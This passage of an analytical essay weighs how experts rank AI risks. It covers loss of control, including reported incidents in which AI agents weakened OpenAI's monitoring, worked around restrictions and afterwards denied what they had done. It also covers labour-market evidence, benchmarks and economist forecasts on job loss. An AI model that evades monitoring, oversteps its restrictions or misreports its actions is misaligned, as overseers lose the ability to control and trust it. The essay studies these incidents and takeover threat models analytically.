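Developers might watch a model more closely if they thought it could cause a catastrophe. But they may also use their most capable models internally first, where outsiders can't see them. Field and colleagues got a clear answer from 20 interviewees, half of whom expected companies not to release models that can do AI research.

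Christiano also worries about security. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. If a company slowed down because its model seemed dangerous, a rival could steal the model or the methods and carry on. He thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to 12 months, but he admits few people agree.

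### From a small incident to an irreversible catastrophe

Hugging Face survived the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped its agents. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists abilities that AI would need to improve greatly to cause an irreversible loss of control: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents showed crude versions of several of these abilities.

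Such incidents could justify a threefold increase in an expert's estimate of the risk of losing control, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an expert sees a 15% chance that AI becomes powerful enough within three years to overcome any attempt to stop it. The expert thinks there is a 20% chance that such an AI would try to take control, and a 50% chance that people would fail to prevent it. The risk is 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5%. After the incidents, the expert triples the odds that the AI would try, which raises that probability to 43%, and raises the chance of failed prevention to 70%. The risk is now 0.15 × 0.43 × 0.7 ≈ 4.5%.

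That is a big increase, but misbehaviour by today's agents could not raise the estimate above 15% unless it also changed the expert's view of how soon AI will be powerful enough. Mathematical proofs could change that view, and if they raised the 15% to 30%, the risk would double again to 9%. An estimate of around 10% over a short period therefore depends heavily on believing that superintelligence could arrive very soon. Someone who gives that a 1% chance can accept everything in the UN panel's account and still put the risk of a takeover in that period below 1%.

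Tripling the odds may also be too much, because the AI that could cause a catastrophe doesn't exist yet. Developers can still change how they train it, and small incidents give them a reason to. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. Experts should take such responses into account, though fixes that work on present agents might fail on ones that understand and plan around them. The panel's warning about successful containment applies in both directions here, since an incident that ended well is poor evidence that the next one will end either well or in catastrophe.

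### Probabilities without frequency data

Critics objected to putting numbers on the risk of extinction from AI. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Journalists nevertheless hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science as an expert measurement. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and argues that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the probability at 10–20%, told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

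Christiano largely agrees about what the numbers represent. He wrote that his figures are subjective beliefs about roughly how big the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Even a rough number is clearer than words such as "meaningful risk", which could mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another. Numbers also make misreadings easier to catch. Shendruk, for example, says Hubinger's estimate runs to 2030, but Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which is more than twice as long.

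The lack of data is a good reason not to treat 10% as more reliable than 3% or 20%, but a figure close to zero would also need evidence. Most of the argument for ranking loss of control higher doesn't depend on any such figure, since people can check whether agents evaded their restrictions and whether developers noticed.

### Persistence or hostile aims

OpenAI suggested that the agents which weakened its monitoring might have shown "benign" over-persistence, though it said it had no satisfying explanation. That would mean the agents pursued their task too stubbornly and treated safeguards as obstacles. Much of the other evidence fits this explanation. Most of the incidents Anthropic reported on October 9 involved a model working around a restriction, and the message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt was useful in the tests they had been given.

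Persistence doesn't explain the concealment as easily. An agent that was only trying to finish its task would have little reason to deny afterwards what it had done, unless it had also learned in training that admitting to broken rules lowers its score. This explanation doesn't require hostility either, but it is close to what Christiano fears, because an agent that hides whatever would lower its score is hard to supervise.

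The threat model requires only an agent that is capable enough to succeed and willing to remove whatever stands in its way, even if it has no hostile aims. The size of the risk still depends on whether the agent is merely stubborn or has wider aims. A stubborn agent should stop when its task ends or when somebody clearly tells it to, while an agent with wider aims would try to keep its access. Companies could check their records for this difference. If agents nearly always stop, experts should lower their estimates of the risk, and developers could reduce it further by rewarding agents for giving up.

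### Company interests

Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction benefits the industry by distracting from harm AI causes now. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei's plan would require assessments and testing, which the richest companies can most easily afford. Its waiting period would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, a group that included Anthropic in late 2026. The plan could therefore slow the leading companies while protecting them from newcomers.

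Commercial interest does not explain some of the individual warnings well. Coxon left the industry. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was not good publicity for a company about to seek investors. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Anthropic also intended to warn those investors of "catastrophic or existential risks", but a company has legal reasons to disclose every risk it can think of.

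The same Reuters article describes videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind insist that their fears are sincere and not marketing. Nanda gave his estimate in one of them. A sincere estimate can still be wrong, and people who join AI companies may think the technology is more powerful than the evidence supports. But some of these researchers also criticize the companies' preferred policy. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, said the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how much competition prevents each of them from slowing down alone.

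Participants in the 2025 interviews spoke anonymously, a year before Amodei's essays, and had little publicity to gain from naming automated AI research as a severe and urgent risk. Some owned shares or hoped for a career in the field, which may have biased their beliefs. But they held those beliefs before the incidents, the letter and the plans for regulation, so none of these can have caused them.

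## Job loss: test scores, forecasts and employment data

Governments count jobs every month, so experts can find out fairly soon whether mass unemployment has started, but they have no such figures for engineered pandemics or loss of control. Expert concern about jobs could therefore depend on what employers do as well as on what AI models can do. Since 2025, models have become much better at paid work, but US unemployment has stayed low.

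### Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's data

In 2023 Amodei told US senators that biological weapons worried him most. In May 2025 he emphasized job loss, saying in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He meant jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting.

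Amodei's warnings have varied in strength since then. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. His message was softer in May, when *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

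Neither capability nor employment data explains these changes in Amodei's message well. He softened it in May, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and sharpened it again in June, when unemployment was 4.2%. His audience may explain more. The May article appeared on the day Anthropic briefed the financial industry, a potential customer, while his June remarks came with policy proposals. He also kept warning about other dangers, so he added job loss to his list of urgent risks without clearly displacing any others.

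Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, has been less alarmed. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 essay in which McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation, and that people with more expertise got better results from it.

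This evidence seriously weakens the claim that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale, but the headline overstates it, because Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030. McCrory's comparison can also miss the people Amodei was most worried about. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't count towards any occupation. And if experienced workers get more out of Claude, employers may have less reason to hire beginners.

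### The Remote Labor Index

Most AI tests measure short tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete paid projects, mostly collected from freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which at least two of them think the agent met the brief at least as well as the freelancer and that a reasonable client would accept its work.

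In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Some agents delivered corrupted files, or eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The projects Manus completed successfully were mostly cheap, making up only 1.2% of the total value. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

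Scores rose partly because the models were better and partly because the testers changed their methods. By July they had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Businesses could use the same methods, so the higher scores are good evidence of what AI can now do, but weaker evidence of how much the models themselves improved.

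The index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or being part of a team, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at such work. Epoch AI tried to test something closer to a whole job by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

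### How a test score could lead to unemployment

An employer will replace a worker with AI only if AI costs less, counting failed attempts. If Claude Fable 5 had used its whole $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $930 in July, because five out of six attempts failed. Freelancers had charged $633 on average. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360, and clients would still have to check each result. These are upper estimates, because agents may spend less than the limit and clients can learn which projects to give them. But they suggest that this rise in the success rate could make AI cheaper than freelancers for this work.

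The gap between what machines can do and what they can do at a competitive cost is far larger for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

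The remaining steps are adoption, demand and new tasks. In an invented example, clients buy 100 hours of work from freelancers, and AI can do 40% of it acceptably and cheaply. If clients hand over only half of what AI can do, AI takes 20% of the work. Lower prices lead clients to order 10% more, so people do 80% of 110 hours, or 88 hours. Writing briefs for the AI agents and checking their work adds five hours, for a total of 93, which is 7% less human work than before. With the same 40% score, the reduction would be about 25% if clients handed over nine-tenths of what AI can do.

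Amodei's softer message of May 2026 depends heavily on how much demand grows. In what economists call the Jevons paradox, using something more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays the same only if customers want ten times as much output. If they want three times as much, seven in ten of the jobs disappear. Tenfold growth in demand is plausible for software but unlikely for tax returns.

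### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI company staff and policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Participants made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, as well as overall forecasts that took every possibility into account.

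The rapid scenario is extreme. AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and does so as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts were:

| Measure | 2025 | 2030, slow progress | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
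| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

Even if AI could replace every paralegal at no extra cost, the median economist would expect unemployment of 6% in 2030, far below Amodei's 10–20%. For people aged 20 to 24, the forecast is 11% if AI progresses rapidly and 9% if it progresses slowly. The economists therefore disagree with Amodei about more than how fast AI will improve. They expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, as happened with electricity and personal computers, and pointed to shortages of energy and chips.

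The unemployment rate can greatly understate job loss because it counts only people who are looking for work. If 600 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 26 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 4.2%. If 30 of the workers then lose their jobs and give up looking, one job in 20 has gone, but the rate rises only to 4.4%. The participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, is a better measure of lasting damage. In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest comes from trends such as an ageing population.

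These medians also don't show the chance of a much worse outcome. The economists' combined answers imply a roughly one-in-seven chance that, if AI progress is rapid, participation would be below 45% in 2050, with tens of millions of people out of the workforce. An expert who ranks risks by their worst plausible outcomes could rank job loss much higher than one who looks at the median, even if the two agree on every forecast.

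Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of the economists' disagreement. Differences over what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for about 40% of the total spread in forecasts of participation in 2050. Differences over how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.2%, and most of the remainder was each economist's own uncertainty. Some economists may have pictured a more capable AI than others within the same scenario, which would exaggerate the gap between the two figures. Still, the result suggests that another impressive model would do little to resolve the disagreement about jobs.

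It would also barely change the overall forecast. If an economist doubled the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28%, the expected labor force participation rate in 2030 would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, or some 750,000 people. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Although the panels had different members, this is what one would expect from experts who think adoption matters more than capability.

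These forecasts may underestimate the risk. The survey ended before Claude Mythos Preview, the big rises on the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's mathematical results, all of which make the slow scenario less likely. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Salience can also make people underestimate a risk when the evidence they recall most easily is a chart showing little change over decades.

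### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most worrying employment evidence concerns early-career workers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since generative AI spread, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. This pattern fits Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs better than any national unemployment figure does.

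A relative fall of 13% can happen without dismissals if employment in the group grows more slowly than elsewhere, or if firms don't replace junior workers who leave or get promoted. Such a fall could also be too small to notice in national data. If the affected group were 2% of all workers, for example, losing 13% of its jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.3%. Another 2025 study, by Gimbel and colleagues, found that the overall mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable, and both findings could easily be correct.

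The main dispute is whether AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If firms were replacing junior staff with chatbots, the firms that used chatbots should have cut the most. A general slowdown in hiring office workers would explain the Danish pattern better. But AI could still have contributed. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people later, and firms that don't use AI can lose business to firms that do.

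Wages are also hard to interpret. Davis found in 2026 that employment in highly exposed parts of the economy had lagged since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Lower demand for workers would normally put some pressure on pay, but average pay can hold up if the missing workers are the lowest paid. Karger and colleagues consider the US payroll results consistent with firms relying on fewer, more experienced people.

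The payroll evidence is a reason to think it more likely that AI is already making it harder for some young people to start a career. It is much weaker evidence for unemployment of 10–20%, which would require the losses to spread to older workers and other occupations. Following the same young people for several years would show whether they soon find comparable work elsewhere, in which case the early setback would matter far less.

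### Mathematicians before and after October 6

Mathematics offers a useful test of timing, because AI advanced there in a few conspicuous steps. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions during the busiest part of this period:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
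| May | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry posed by Paul Erdős |
| August | OpenAI announces ten advances in mathematics and computer science |
| September | An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, becomes public |
| September 17 | The survey opens |
| October 6 | OpenAI releases more than 700 solutions to open problems |
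| October 8 | The survey closes |

About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, so the largest demonstration can't have caused the result, though the announcements of August and September could have.

Changes in employment are a less likely cause. Universities had hardly begun hiring for the following year, and the respondents' published comments were mostly about what might happen to jobs and funding. One feared that administrators would compare $2,000 of AI use with a postdoctoral position costing $40,000 a year. Another thought AI might just as plausibly increase the demand for mathematicians. The respondents seem to have reacted to what AI could do, before it had measurably affected their job market.

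The 70% figure is easy to overinterpret. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 88% counts the same as someone who decided to leave. The question also didn't mention AI, although the rest of the survey did, so worries about research budgets could have influenced the answers. Some respondents might leave because they dislike working with AI, which is a loss to the field but differs from losing a job. Brandenberger et al. call the survey an informal temperature check. They recruited respondents through colleagues and group chats, so worried people may be overrepresented.

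The October release was nevertheless an important demonstration that AI can do a large part of research mathematics. A single proof might come from a problem that happens to suit AI, but the release included hundreds of solutions, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Mathematicians who had followed the field closely had less to learn from it. On October 5, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) had already written in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models could produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

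Etingof and Gerovitch expect the profession to shift towards understanding, judging and explaining mathematics, including what AI produces. They did not conclude that mathematicians would become obsolete. These are the new tasks in the threat model for job loss, but a mathematical proof is not evidence of how many people universities will pay to do them. AI's success in mathematics is also a poor guide to how well it will do other office work, because a computer usually can't check the result.

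### Slow harm and sudden harm

In the expert surveys, unemployment tends to rank below weapons and cyberattacks, perhaps partly because it builds up slowly. US workforce participation fell suddenly during the COVID-19 pandemic, by 3.2 percentage points between February and April 2020. In the economists' rapid scenario, AI accounts for a larger fall, about 4.2 points, but it is spread over more than two decades, so no single month would produce headlines like those of April 2020. If the pandemic's fall had reversed steadily over two years, and AI's grew steadily from 2026 to 2050, AI would account for about 16 times as many lost years of workforce participation.

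Experts can still have good reasons to rank the sudden harm first. A gradual change gives people time to retrain, and much of it may happen through earlier retirement or young people choosing other careers, which hurts less than dismissal. It also gives governments time to correct a policy that isn't working, which may not be possible after a sudden catastrophe.

Researchers could test whether experts rank sudden harm above slow harm because slow harm leaves more time to act, or because they overlook it. They could describe two harms that affect the same number of people, with the same lost income and the same chance of recovery, one over a month and the other over 20 years. Experts who rate both as equally severe and equally easy to prevent, but still rank the sudden one first, are probably responding to its vividness. So are experts who change their ranking once they see the totals side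 by side. Experts who keep their ranking and explain that the slow harm leaves more time to act are making a judgement, and others can check whether the explanation is true.

The economists' forecasts give some reason to doubt that governments will respond to job loss in time. They gave universal basic income and a job guarantee less than a 1% chance each of becoming US policy by the end of 2026, and they gave none of the six policies in the survey more than a 15% chance. Some participants implied that governments would not act soon because AI had not yet caused enough disruption. If governments wait for visible damage, the extra time that a slow harm allows is much less useful, and experts who rank job loss low because there is time to respond should rank it higher.
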